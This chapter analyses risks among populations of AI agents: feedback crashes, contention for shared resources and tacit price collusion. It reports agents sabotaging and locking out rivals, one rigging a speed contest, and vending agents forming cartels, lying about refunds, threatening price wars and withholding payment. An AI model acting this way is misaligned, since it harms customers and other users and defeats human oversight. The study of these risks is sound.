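The CFTC and the SEC, the two main American market regulators, jointly produced the official inquiry, *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010). *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes its account at length. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began using a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts (futures on the S&P 500 share index) worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to keep its sales at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

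High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts at first. These firms rarely hold much for long, so they soon began selling too. In 14 seconds they traded over 27,000 contracts, mostly with one another, but bought only about 200 more than they sold, according to the regulators' findings in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. This raised the trading volume, and the fund's program responded by selling faster.

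By 2:45:28 the standing offers to buy had fallen to less than 1% of their morning level. The exchange's safeguard then halted trading in the contract for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed, although some individual shares kept falling for several minutes.

Later research disputed parts of this account. An early version of *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues, 2011) concluded that high-frequency traders had not triggered the crash but had made it worse. The final version stressed that these traders' pattern of buying and selling did not change as prices fell. The fast traders and the other middlemen together never held more than 6,000 contracts, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000. On this reading, the fast programs were working normally, but their normal trading was inadequate in these conditions.

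Others questioned the fund's role. The data firm Nanex argued that the fund's program never sold at whatever price buyers were offering. Menkveld and Yueshen found that half of its orders did, and suggested that the usual link between the futures and a matching share fund had broken down. *The 10th Anniversary of the Flash Crash*, a retrospective by the financial industry body SIFMA, also lists illegal manipulation among the causes. Most of these disputes are about what set off the fall and who deserves the blame, and they don't challenge the broader point that programs with simple rules can produce a crash that none of their owners wanted.

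The crash was partly the failure of a single program. The same fund had made a sale of similar size within the previous year, using some manual trading and a program that took account of price and time. In that earlier sale, the first 75,000 contracts took five hours to sell, according to The TRADE's *Mutual fund algo was 'flash crash' smoking gun*. In 2010 the program sold 35,000 in under 14 minutes. A careful reviewer might have objected to a rule that ignored price, but the damage also depended on an unsettled market and on how the other programs reacted.

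### Would a mixture of models help?

One remedy for shared failures is to use models from different companies, but the benefit depends on how far those models share the same faults. Suppose, for illustration, that errors have a correlation of 0.3 within one family of models and 0.05 between families. A large population from one family is then statistically equivalent to about three independent agents. Splitting it equally among four families lowers the average correlation to about 0.11 and makes the population equivalent to about nine. If the correlation between families were 0.2, the same split would be equivalent to only about four. Models from different companies learn from much of the same public text, so the higher correlation cannot be ruled out.

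Variety among agents can also slow contagion. If a message cannot take hold in half the agents, R falls by half, so an outbreak with R = 1.8 drops to 0.9 and dies out. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to spread their action messages even when the researchers had planted them in its instructions, while GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. But the protection depends on the message, since GPT-5.4 resisted the message about AI supremacy in a separate test.

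A mixed population of models has drawbacks. It may include weaker models that are easier to deceive. In another of Anthropic's experiments, an agent had to choose routes based on reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. When that scout lied often, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%. Models with different habits may also coordinate badly, like the cars trained on American and Indian driving rules. A uniform population is also easier to repair, because a warning that works on one copy of a model will probably work on the others.

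The case for using different models is strongest for monitors, the models that watch other agents for bad behaviour. A monitor built on the same model as the agents may miss the errors it is meant to catch, or be fooled by the same message. Anderson recommends that monitors always be different models, ideally from a different family. This is much cheaper than diversifying the whole population, and an operator can do it without anyone else's agreement.

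Elsewhere, operators have less reason to use a mix of models. Each wants the best model for the price, while a mixed population mostly benefits everyone else. Nearly all the widely used agents that Staufer and colleagues reviewed already ran on one of three model families. Some variety is easy to add, however. The agents that chose the same branch name had all started at once, and an operator could stagger their starts or give them different starting information.

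Variety among agents would not remove the danger of feedback. The programs in the flash crash belonged to many firms and followed different rules, but prices still fell. A five-second trading pause helped stop the fall, and it was possible because a single exchange ran the market in the contracts being traded. Agents that interact on the open internet have no central exchange that could pause them.

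## Competition and conflict over shared resources

Agents that never communicate can still interfere with one another because they use the same servers, networks and human reviewers. These are common-pool resources, meaning resources that many can draw on and that each use depletes. Some, such as servers, recover as soon as demand falls, so overuse causes congestion but no lasting loss. Others, such as fisheries, recover slowly or not at all, so heavy use now leaves less for later.

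### The capacity game

In the simplest model of congestion, N agents share a resource that can serve C of them in each round. Each agent decides whether to use it without knowing what the others will do. If more than C agents use it, it is overloaded, and if fewer do, some capacity is wasted. Economists call this the El Farol problem, after a bar that people enjoy only when it isn't crowded.

Suppose seven agents share a resource with room for two. If each draws independently with probability 2/7, average demand is exactly two, but it varies from round to round. The chance of an overload is 1 minus the chances that nobody, one agent or two agents draw:

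1 − (5/7)⁷ − 7(2/7)(5/7)⁶ − 21(2/7)²(5/7)⁵ ≈ 1 − 0.095 − 0.266 − 0.319 = 0.32.

Now suppose that all seven always make the same choice, and that they draw in 2/7 of the rounds. Average demand is still two.

| Seven agents, capacity two | Independent choices | Identical choices |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds with an overload | 32% | 29% |
| Excess demand, averaged over all rounds | 0.46 | 1.43 |
| Excess demand in an overloaded round | 1.4 | 5 |
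| Unused capacity, averaged over all rounds | 0.46 | 1.43 |

When the agents move together, overloads are slightly less frequent, but the average excess is three times as large because every overload brings all seven agents to a resource built for two. More capacity also goes unused, since no agent draws in the other rounds. An operator who only counted overloads would think things had improved.

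Independent agents are easier to serve in large numbers. If 7,000 agents act independently and send an average of 2,000 requests per round in total, a provider that can handle 2,100 would be overloaded in only about 0.4% of rounds. If either all 7,000 or none sent a request in each round, the spare capacity would hardly help, and the provider would be overloaded by 4,900 requests in 29% of rounds.

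### Seven small models and a coin flip

Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, played this game with seven copies of small, old language models such as GPT-2. In each round a model received a string of digits showing how many agents had drawn in recent rounds, and it predicted the next digit. Software outside the model turned the prediction into f, the forecast chance that demand would stay within capacity. The agent then drew with probability

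p·f + (1 − p)(1 − f),

where p is a setting between 0 and 1. An agent with p near 1 follows its model's forecast, and one with p near 0 does the opposite. Agents gained a point for drawing when there was room or for holding back when there was not. Otherwise they lost a point.

Johnson compared five kinds of population at every capacity from 1 to 6. In the first, each agent flipped a coin weighted to C/N. The second had identical models that adjusted p by trial and error. The third had different models with p fixed at 1, the fourth had different models that adjusted p, and the fifth added a tendency to form groups. Johnson calculated the results for the first two and ran each of the other three 20 times at each capacity, with 500 rounds per run. Above a C/N of about 0.5, the two most elaborate populations had almost no overloads, while below it the coin flippers had the fewest. Johnson concludes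 that more sophisticated populations do worse when resources are scarce.

The comparison doesn't support such a general conclusion. The population that does best under scarcity is a formula describing agents that already draw at exactly the right average rate. The agents in the experimental runs knew neither C nor N, although the software around them used C to interpret their forecasts. The result therefore shows that agents set to the right rate do better than agents that have to find it, which would be true of both clever and simple agents. An engineer who knows C and N could set any model to draw at random at that same average rate.

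The groups, which Johnson calls tribes, were also built in. Software let agents with similar values of p form groups and leave those that did badly, and Johnson acknowledges that agents might not form such groups by themselves. The groups reduced overloads when resources were scarce. The seven agents usually split into groups of three, three and one, and two opposed groups of three change total demand less than all seven acting together.

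Johnson also reports that some agents do well while the system fails. At a capacity of one, group members that followed their forecasts won 84% of rounds, although the resource overloaded in 92%. Agents win an overloaded round by holding back, so these agents earned nearly all of their wins by going without the resource.

*Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026), a companion paper published the month before, used larger models. Mori and Johnson put three or four agents in the game and told them both the number of agents (N) and the resource's capacity (C). With four agents and room for two, large models such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5 overloaded the resource in 72.5% of rounds, and small models did so in 53.8%. Agents flipping a coin would overload it in 31.25% of rounds.

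This answers the objection that the agents didn't know the capacity, but the coin is still an odd standard, because it does not maximise an agent's score. An agent that holds back scores only if all three others draw, whereas an agent that draws scores if at most one other does. If everyone draws with the same probability x, the two choices are equally good when

(1 − x)²(1 + 2x) = x³,

which gives x ≈ 0.65. Selfish agents that had worked this out would overload the resource in 57% of rounds. By that standard the small models did about as well as one could expect from self-interested players, and only the large ones did badly. Even that difference is uncertain, since Mori and Johnson varied several other things between runs, including the personalities they gave the agents. Personality mattered a great deal. In groups of three large models with a single place to share, agents with an optimistic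 personality caused overloads in 89% of rounds and cautious ones in 25%.

### Crowding among newer models

Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) found a similar problem in a better-controlled experiment with current models, reported in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*. They gave nine agents one job each and one last chance to finish it. Server A could take six jobs and server B two, so eight of the nine agents could succeed. The status report still listed A as down, but the researchers showed every agent a record of a job that A had just completed.

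Four of the five models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, sent nearly every job to A, so six jobs finished and B sat idle. The fifth, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, spread its jobs but favoured B, the smaller server, and finished 4.9 on average. If each agent had chosen A at random 74% of the time, about 7.4 jobs would have finished. The agents were not gaining individually at the group's expense. When the other eight all choose A, an agent succeeds six times in nine if it joins them and every time if it chooses B.

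Telling agents how many rivals they had did not reliably help. Claude Haiku 5.5 chose server A every time, with or without that information. In a separate trial with both servers working, 12 groups of 16 agents running on GPT-6 Luna all behaved the same way. All 16 agents went to server A, the ten that failed to get a place switched to server B, and the eight still waiting went back to A. When the researchers hid the report of recent traffic, the jobs finished sooner.

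Crowding did no harm when there was enough slack. With six jobs left instead of nine, or with one more round before the deadline, every job that could finish did, even though the agents still all made the same choice. Identical choices are therefore a poor warning sign by themselves. The harm depends on how much demand arrives at one place compared with what that place can handle in time.

Agents that can retry without limit may do far more damage. In an experiment by Anthropic, agents managed job queues for a system with limited bandwidth and had no other way to coordinate. They soon wrote programs that requested a place 30 times a second. One run produced 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117, or about one in 20,000. Ten such programs could send that many requests in a little over two hours. Each agent presumably sent requests so often because a slower one would lose its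 place to the others, but together they used up the bandwidth they were competing for. The brief published account doesn't give the number of agents or how typical the run was.

### Resources that can run out

Research on depletion began with agents that learned from scratch. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn from rewards in a shared environment, where each agent's best action depends on what the others do. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) had two agents gather apples in a simple video game. Each agent could fire a beam at the other, and two hits temporarily removed the target from play. Firing earned no reward by itself. When apples grew back quickly, the agents mostly left each other alone, but when apples were scarce, they learned to fire often. They could not talk or agree to share, so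 aggression was one of the few responses to scarcity that the game allowed.

In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) had twelve agents play a game of collecting apples, which grew back faster when other apples were nearby. A patch stripped bare stayed bare until the next game. An agent alone on a small map learned to harvest sustainably. In the group, the agents at first wandered at random and left plenty of apples. After about 900 games, they had become good at harvesting and stripped the map so fast that they collected fewer than half as many apples as when they wandered.

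The harvest recovered after about 1,500 games, when the agents learned to use their beams. Each hit removed an agent for 25 steps, so fewer were harvesting at any time and the apples could grow back. When only one of the twelve had a beam, it guarded a territory, harvested it sustainably and gathered more than the others. Inequality was greater on maps with easily defended areas.

Language models can at least discuss how to share a resource. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which five agents share a resource for twelve simulated months. In one version, the resource is a lake with 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents choose their catches privately and then talk, and the remaining fish double, up to 100 tons. Each agent can take 10 tons a month indefinitely. If they take 12 tons each, 40 tons remain and grow to 80. The same catch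 the next month leaves 20 tons, which grow to 40, and the agents empty the lake in the third month.

GPT-4o did best of the 15 models tested, sustaining the shared resource for the full year in 53.3% of runs. Most of the others never did. Conversation between agents reduced overuse by 21%. When a greedy newcomer that had missed the earlier discussions joined an established group of four, GPT-4o sustained the resource in 33.3% of runs, although in some runs the others persuaded the newcomer to take less.

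Newer models still have trouble when there isn't enough for everyone. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mistral Large 3, on a version of the fishery in which each agent also needed seven fish a round to survive. When fish were plentiful, groups got through without anyone starving in 52.5% of runs. When agents could also write binding rules and vote on them, the figure was 75%, though with 40 runs in each condition the improvement might be due to chance. When the lake could not feed all five agents, rules raised the success rate only from zero to 2.5%. Agents often proposed expelling a member but passed only 1.6% of the proposals whose preview named the member to be expelled. A starting reserve of 100 fish raised the success rate to 27.5%, mostly without expulsions.

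When agents overuse a scarce shared resource, the cause may be short-sightedness more than selfishness. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had four copies of a model draw electricity from a shared reserve that refilled fastest when it was partly full. The agents could not communicate and were told to keep their own supply going. Groups running on GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3 all preserved the reserve when it could refill as fast as they needed. When their needs were 20% above its fastest refill rate, they took five to seven rounds to drain it below the level at which it refilled fastest, and then suffered shortages themselves. The researchers calculated that even selfish users would have used less and kept the reserve healthy if they had given reasonable weight to the future.

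The clearest pattern across these experiments is that agents manage shared resources well enough when supply is plentiful and badly when it is scarce. It is less clear how far this pattern extends, because the agents in Rehm's fishery and the energy experiment ran on models well behind the best of late 2026, and a real server or fishery usually has an owner who can step in.

### Three agents with incompatible instructions

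Agents can also come into direct conflict when they need the same thing for different purposes. Anthropic told three copies of the same model to translate one program, each into a different programming language. At first, none had any information about the others. All three had extensive control over the machine where the program ran, and the researchers watched them for up to four hours. The company got the idea for the test from something it had seen in real use.

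With every model tested, agents soon treated one another's work as deliberate obstruction. They shut down one another's programs, locked one another out and disguised their own software so that rivals would leave it alone. No one had asked them to sabotage each other, but each was trying to finish its task and saw its work repeatedly undone.

Over 120 runs per model, most of these conflicts between agents running on the older Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6 ended when one agent shut out the rest, or did not end at all. Agents running on Opus 4.8 or the Mythos models mostly settled their conflicts within two hours, and 98% of the Mythos 5 runs ended in a truce. In many successful runs, the agents worked out that they had conflicting orders, removed the harmful software and asked for a human to decide.

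The 98% figure, though encouraging, describes only how the runs ended. In some runs with Mythos 5 and its predecessor Mythos Preview, one agent won by force before giving back control. Anthropic concludes that more capable models are not necessarily more cooperative and can take forceful action faster. A truce may also fail to give users what they wanted. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a contest to see which language ran fastest, and the losers abandoned their instructions. One agent had looked for a measure of speed that seemed neutral but would favour its own language.

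This conflict meets the test for a population risk because it would not have happened with only one agent. It also depended on a mistake by the people in charge, who gave three agents incompatible orders and the power to lock one another out. Such mistakes seem fairly likely in a company where different teams start their own agents.

### Websites and volunteer reviewers

Outside the laboratory, the best evidence of pressure on shared resources comes from websites and open-source software. The growth in AI traffic that Cloudflare recorded in 2025 has continued. In September 2026, *AI bots now account for 13% of all web traffic* (Benjamin, 2026) reported that visits from bots harvesting web pages for AI had risen by more than 60% in a year, based on data from the company 51Degrees. DataDome, which sells protection against bots, recorded a 41.5% rise in AI agent traffic in the third quarter,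 according to *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta* (Pogorelec, 2026).

These companies count different things, and growth in traffic doesn't measure how often sites slowed down or failed. Many harvesting bots are simple programs that follow links, not agents, but site owners pay for the extra traffic either way. *AI Bots Keep Overloading Servers. Should Website Owners Keep Paying?* (Montti, 2026) describes a 300% surge in automated traffic that brought site owners no new revenue. If half of the AI traffic really comes from Meta, however, Meta could reduce a large part of the problem by changing its policy.

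The strain on open-source projects comes more from the number of contributions. Anyone can propose a change to such a project by sending a pull request, which a maintainer, often a volunteer, then has to review. *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026* (Lamb, 2026) reports that Apache DataFusion, a database project, had about 300 open pull requests in the summer and 500 by mid-October. The number of people sending their first one each month more than tripled between June and October. One account sent 12 in under three hours. If each took 20 minutes to review, a maintainer would need four hours to get through them.

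Writing a change used to require enough effort to show that the author cared about the project. A cheap agent now costs about 14 cents an hour, but the reviewer's time is as valuable as ever. In an earlier post, *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects*, Lamb (2026) complains that replies to his review comments often arrive within minutes and appear to be unedited AI output. He would rather work with an AI tool directly than through a person who passes on its answers.

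Other projects report the same problem. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Vanderose, 2026) found that the number of pull requests that maintainers marked as low-quality AI work rose in mid-2025 and peaked in May 2026. Maintainers rarely accepted them. The later fall may not mean that the problem is easing, since DataFusion's surge came in the autumn and maintainers differ in what they mark. Some gave no reason except that a change looked like AI. A Linux Foundation survey, described in *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026), found that the largest projects suffer most and that their maintainers now rank burnout as their top concern.

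Agents can overwhelm one another in the same way. When Anthropic had 80 agents build a game together for 12 hours, agents running on Opus 4.6 opened 980 pull requests and agents running on Sonnet 4.6 opened 876, but they completed few of them because the changes conflicted. Agents running on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided this mainly by each keeping to their own files, much as the apple gatherers had divided up the map. Only the Sonnet 5 agents shared work and still completed a high proportion of their pull requests.

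### Quotas, prices and protocols

A quota is the most direct remedy for overuse. DataFusion now limits how many pull requests a contributor can have open. A limit of one request a second would have cut the polling in Anthropic's job queue by about 97%. Reid and colleagues recommend monitoring, enforceable quotas, and penalties that grow with repeated offences. In the game with seven agents and two places, a strict rota would prevent overloads and waste.

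Quotas work only if operators can be identified. An operator who opens a hundred accounts gets a hundred quotas, and most agents do not disclose that they are AI, let alone who runs them. Projects have responded by restricting all unfamiliar contributors, human or AI. *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects* (Chiang, 2026) reports that GitHub, the main site for hosting open-source code, now lets maintainers limit who may send pull requests. This protects reviewers, but it also shuts out beginners who would have become maintainers. Chiang adds that it does not stop malicious changes from trusted accounts, which caused some of the worst recent attacks.

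Charging for requests can limit them even when no one knows who owns the agents. If each request to the job queue had cost a tenth of a cent, the run with 2.4 million requests would have cost $2,400, or about $20 for every accepted job. Few operators would pay that for long, and they would have a reason to make their agents send fewer requests. Removing a reward has a similar effect. The software project curl ended its bug bounty, which had paid people for reporting security flaws and so gave them a reason to submit reports of any quality.

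Charging also has problems. A fee high enough to discourage a company's ten thousand agents may also keep out a student with one agent, which is why Tomašev and colleagues propose equal budgets in an artificial currency. Agents may also respond badly to competition over price. *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (2025) cites a simulated water auction by Mao and colleagues in which language-model agents bid more aggressively when water was scarcer, and fewer of them survived. If every agent reacts to the same price in the same way, they may all rush in when it falls and leave when it rises, as they did with the two servers.

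Some protocols are meant to spread out agents' use of shared resources. Engineers have long programmed computers to wait a random time before retrying a failed request, so that they don't all retry at once. Ezaki and colleagues similarly included a random number in each agent's prompt, without explaining its purpose. When the numbers differed, groups running on GPT-6.1 Sol finished an average of 7.25 out of eight possible jobs, up from 6. When all nine agents saw the same number, they finished only 5.12. Agents running on Haiku 5.5 didn't use the numbers until they were given a rule for doing so. With a rule that specified which server each agent should choose, groups running on either model finished about 7.5 jobs.

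A protocol can also use existing differences between agents. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) instructed agents to work out a division of labour from the situation and then take the part that matched their publicly known role. In GovSim, the total catch was 400 with this method, compared with 207 when agents tried to predict what the others would do. Identical agents that predict one another tend to reach the same prediction and make the same move. The role-based method works best when all the agents reason in the same way, which an operator can arrange within one company but not on the open internet.

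Such rules are often safer in the ordinary software around the model, where they apply regardless of what the model outputs. A server's owner can also refuse requests that arrive too fast, so most congestion is easier to stop than a false belief spreading among agents. In the dispute over programming languages, the program could end up in only one language, so sharing access would not have settled it. The simplest remedy there is to give one agent permission to change the program and make the others ask a person.

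## Collusion without instruction

Cooperation between agents can prevent harms such as an overloaded server or an emptied lake, but when the agents are sellers, it can hurt customers, who depend on them to compete. Collusion between sellers is tacit when nobody states an agreement. Most research on collusion concerns prices, because economists have a clear account of what competing sellers should charge.

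### The Bertrand game

That account comes from a game named after the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand. Several sellers offer the same product, have the same costs, and set their prices at the same time. Customers buy from the cheapest seller, and sellers tied for the lowest price split the sales equally.

Suppose three sellers each pay $1.50 per bottle of water, and customers will buy a total of 100 bottles a day at any price up to $2.15. If all three charge $2.15, each makes about $22 a day. A seller that drops to $2.14 gets every customer and makes $64. The others then have a reason to cut their price to $2.13, and the cutting stops only when the price is close to $1.50. This can happen with as few as two sellers.

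Real sellers meet repeatedly, so one that undercuts today may pay for it tomorrow. Suppose n sellers all charge the high price, and if anyone undercuts, they all sell at cost for ever after. Let π be the profit that the whole market yields in one period at the high price. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a seller puts on the next period's profit compared with this period's. A seller that keeps to the high price earns π/n in every period, which is worth

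(π/n)(1 + δ + δ² + …) = π / (n(1 − δ)).

A seller that undercuts by a penny earns almost π once and nothing afterwards. Keeping to the high price is at least as good if π / (n(1 − δ)) ≥ π, which means

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

To sustain collusion, three sellers must each give next period's profit a weight of at least 0.67 relative to this period's. Eight sellers need 0.88 and a hundred need 0.99. As the number of sellers grows, each one's share of the collusive profit shrinks, while the reward for undercutting stays the same. A market with thousands of sellers should therefore be hard to rig.

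### Fast responses, identical sellers and common suppliers

The weight δ depends on how long a cheat can profit before the others respond. If software lets sellers watch one another's prices constantly, that time becomes very short. With interest at 5% a year, the condition gives these limits:

| Time before rivals respond | Weight on the next period | Most sellers that could sustain collusion |
|---|---|---|
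| One year | 0.951 | 20 |
| One month | 0.9958 | 240 |
| One day | 0.99986 | 7,300 |
| One minute | 0.9999999 | 10.5 million |

In theory, then, instant monitoring allows even a large number of sellers to sustain a high price. The condition ensures only that no seller would gain by abandoning that price once everyone charges it. Selling at cost is just as stable, and the formula does not explain how thousands of sellers would arrive at the same high price. Turnover also lowers the limit on the number of sellers. If each seller had a 1% chance of leaving the market each day and a newcomer took its place, the limit for daily responses would fall from 7,300 sellers to 98.

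Mistakes are also more likely to end collusion in a large group. Suppose each seller accidentally sets too low a price once in a thousand periods. Collusion among eight sellers would last about 125 periods on average before an accident set off a price war. With a hundred sellers it would last about ten periods, and with a thousand, fewer than two. A more forgiving rule would let collusion survive accidents, but it would also make deliberate cheating more profitable.

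Sellers that run on copies of one model tend to act alike, which changes the sum. Suppose that whenever one seller undercuts, there is a probability q that all the others do so in the same period. On those occasions it gets no more than its usual share, and the condition becomes

δ ≥ 1 − 1/(1 + (1 − q)(n − 1)).

With a hundred sellers and q = 0.9, collusion is as easy as it would be for about 11 independent sellers. But similarity between sellers does not always help them. In Anthropic's prisoner's dilemma, the agents all defected at the same moment, which in a market would mean that all the sellers cut their prices at once.

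A shared pricing supplier removes the protection most directly. If a hundred shops let three suppliers set their prices, and each supplier seeks the highest total profit for its clients, the market in effect has three sellers. If one supplier serves every shop, no rival is left to undercut, so δ no longer matters. This assumes that the shops follow the supplier's prices, since a shop that can override them is still tempted to undercut the others. Shops that rent the same AI model are less closely linked, because the laboratory that owns the model has no stake in what they earn.

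High prices also attract new sellers. An agent that costs 14 cents an hour makes it easy to enter a market for digital products, but it does little to help a seller enter the market for petrol or flats, where the agent is a tiny part of the expense.

### Programs that learned to keep prices high

The experiment that started the modern debate used far simpler programs than language models. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) had two programs set prices by Q-learning, a trial-and-error method. Each program kept a table estimating how much each possible price would earn, given the prices both had charged in the previous period. It usually chose the price with the highest estimate but sometimes chose at random, less often as time went on. After each choice, it corrected the estimate for that price.

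The products were similar but not identical, so some customers would pay a little more for the one they preferred. With a cost of 1, competing sellers would have charged about 1.47, and a single owner of both firms would have charged about 1.92. The programs settled on prices between these two, and their profits were typically 70% to 90% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level.

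High prices alone could have resulted from a failure to learn, so the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single period. The cut was unprofitable, because the other program cut its own price in response, and both took several periods to return to their earlier prices. This response is a milder version of the punishment in the theory, and nobody had programmed it.

The effect weakened as the number of sellers grew, with the average gain falling from 85% for two sellers to 64% for three and 56% for four. The programs valued profit in the next period at 0.95 times profit in the current one. In the simple Bertrand game, that would be enough to sustain collusion among 20 sellers. The comparison is rough because the programs' products were not identical, as they are in that game, but it suggests that the programs had trouble finding a collusive arrangement with far fewer sellers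 than it would take to make one unprofitable.

Critics doubted that this would happen in real markets. The programs needed about 850,000 periods on average to settle, which is 97 years if prices change hourly. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel argued that no firm would use such a slow method, and that the result depended on both sellers using it. Abada and Lambin attributed high prices in such experiments to programs that stopped exploring too early. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes found that prices fell towards the competitive level when programs also learned from what they would have earned at other prices.

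Calvano and colleagues replied that genuine collusion, which punishment sustains, differs from high prices that merely reflect bad learning, and that their programs did punish. They added that a firm could train its program in a simulation before using it. But when Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn tested trained programs against partners they had not trained with, the collusion broke down, because each program had adapted to the behavior of one particular rival. This objection is weaker when all the sellers run on the same model, since each seller's behavior is then likely to be familiar to the others.

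### Petrol stations in Germany

The best field evidence comes from the German petrol stations whose margins rose after pricing software spread in 2017. Germany requires stations to report every price change to a public database, so Assad, Clark and colleagues could follow prices minute by minute. They used sudden changes in behaviour, such as more price changes each day and quicker responses to rivals, to infer which stations had bought the software.

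Stations with no competitor nearby did not raise their margins after adopting the software, so better forecasting of demand is an unlikely explanation. In places with two stations, margins rose only if both had adopted it. An early version of the study put that rise at 28% and found that it took about a year to appear, as one would expect if the programs had to learn. Some of the guesses about which stations used the software could be wrong. Nobody outside the suppliers knew how it worked, so it may have learned to avoid price wars or been designed to avoid them.

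### Language models as sellers

Language models do not need 850,000 periods to learn to keep prices high, because their training data already includes descriptions of price wars. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had pairs of GPT-4 agents compete for 300 periods in a market like Calvano's. The agents could not communicate with each other and were told to pursue long-run profit, with no mention of collusion, yet prices rose above the competitive level. Prices rose less when the instructions added that undercutting a rival could increase sales. An operator could easily write either version without realising that the wording affects prices.

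Agents that can talk to each other collude more extensively. *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents* describes auctions in which agents agreed on price floors, enforced them and took turns at the profitable trades, although nothing in their instructions suggested it. For three models that are now old, the share of games that scored high for illegality was 75% (Grok 4), 51% (OpenAI's o3) and 32% (Claude Sonnet 4).

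Anthropic ran a Bertrand game in August 2026 with between three and eight agents. All paid a wholesale price of 10, and each was to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost at once. In the first round one agent wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on price floors. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public board of listings.

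Anthropic also calls the second result collusion, but matching prices alone don't show this, because perfect competitors in a Bertrand game also charge identical prices, equal to their cost. The strength of the evidence depends on how far the prices were above the cost of 10, and the published account doesn't give the prices or the number of runs. The agreement on price floors is much stronger evidence, since competing sellers would have no use for one.

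### Cartels among vending machines

The longest series of tests comes from Andon Labs, a company that has AI agents run businesses. In its Vending-Bench simulation, an agent starts with $500 and a vending machine and has one simulated year to make money. In the Arena version, several agents run machines at the same location and can email one another. The agents are instructed to do whatever it takes to maximise their balances, which does little to discourage a cartel, although they are not told to form one.

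In February 2026 Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had formed a cartel in the Arena and that the price of bottled water had risen to $3. Its successor Opus 4.7 and the stronger Mythos Preview formed cartels too. All three lied about paying refunds and used their control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices.

Anthropic traced part of this to training. Its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 reports that training Opus 4.7 in business skills and in resisting hostile agents contributed to dishonesty. Anthropic left this training out of Opus 4.8. Anderson writes that the bad behaviour then disappeared. Most of it did, but Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the new model still fixed prices, though less often than its predecessors. In one run it joined an agreement and raised the price of its main drinks by about 34%. It also frequently threatened others with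 a price war if they left the agreed price, which is the punishment that the theory of collusion requires.

The change cost the model money. At the setting where it did best, Opus 4.8 ended the year with $5,787, compared with $7,971 for Opus 4.7 at the same setting. It also sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent suppliers. Anthropic wanted a model that was hard to cheat and didn't cheat others, but at that point it had achieved only one or the other. The two models also differed in other ways, so the change may not explain all of the difference in results.

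When Opus 4.8 turned down a dishonest plan, it seemed to do so out of fear of the consequences. In one case, it reasoned that it should decline because collusion was risky and probably against the rules. The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had cited ethics and integrity. An agent that is honest only because it expects a penalty may not stay honest when it doesn't expect one.

Cartels became more common again with the next model. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's internal business simulations, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. A gap that large would appear by chance about one time in ten if the two models were equally inclined to collude. In five Arena games, only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, but OpenAI's GPT-5.5 never accepted one. Fable 5 called price-fixing unethical and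 illegal in its reasoning, then later in the same run considered passing it off as "market stabilization". It still finished behind both rivals.

Cartels among agents can also collapse, as the theory predicts. Reece (2026) quotes TechCrunch's account of a game in which GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 were all buying drinks at $1.50. Sol persuaded the others to charge at least $2.15, then immediately charged $2.14. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Opus 5 broke eleven agreements, Sol two and Kimi K3 one. Customers benefit when an agreement breaks, but they pay the higher price while it lasts.

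In September, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found no collusion among those three models in four Arena games. Four games are too few to rule it out, since a group that formed cartels in a third of its games would still have about a one in five chance of playing four without one. All three models also deceived their suppliers, so they had not become honest in general. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for.

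These agents often noted that they were in a simulation, and some reasoned that no real customer would suffer. They might take more care with a real shop, or they might not notice that the shop was real. The series does show that the tendency to collude rises and falls from one model to the next and does not simply grow with ability. So developers can influence it if they test for it, which requires putting several agents in the same market.

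### A private channel inside a team

Collusion can also happen in a team whose members are all supposed to share a goal. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on cooperative jobs such as dividing up software tasks. In the runs described in most detail, six agents each chose a task, and the team scored best if they picked tasks that suited their skills and did not overlap. Two randomly chosen agents also had a private channel, with no instructions on how to use it.

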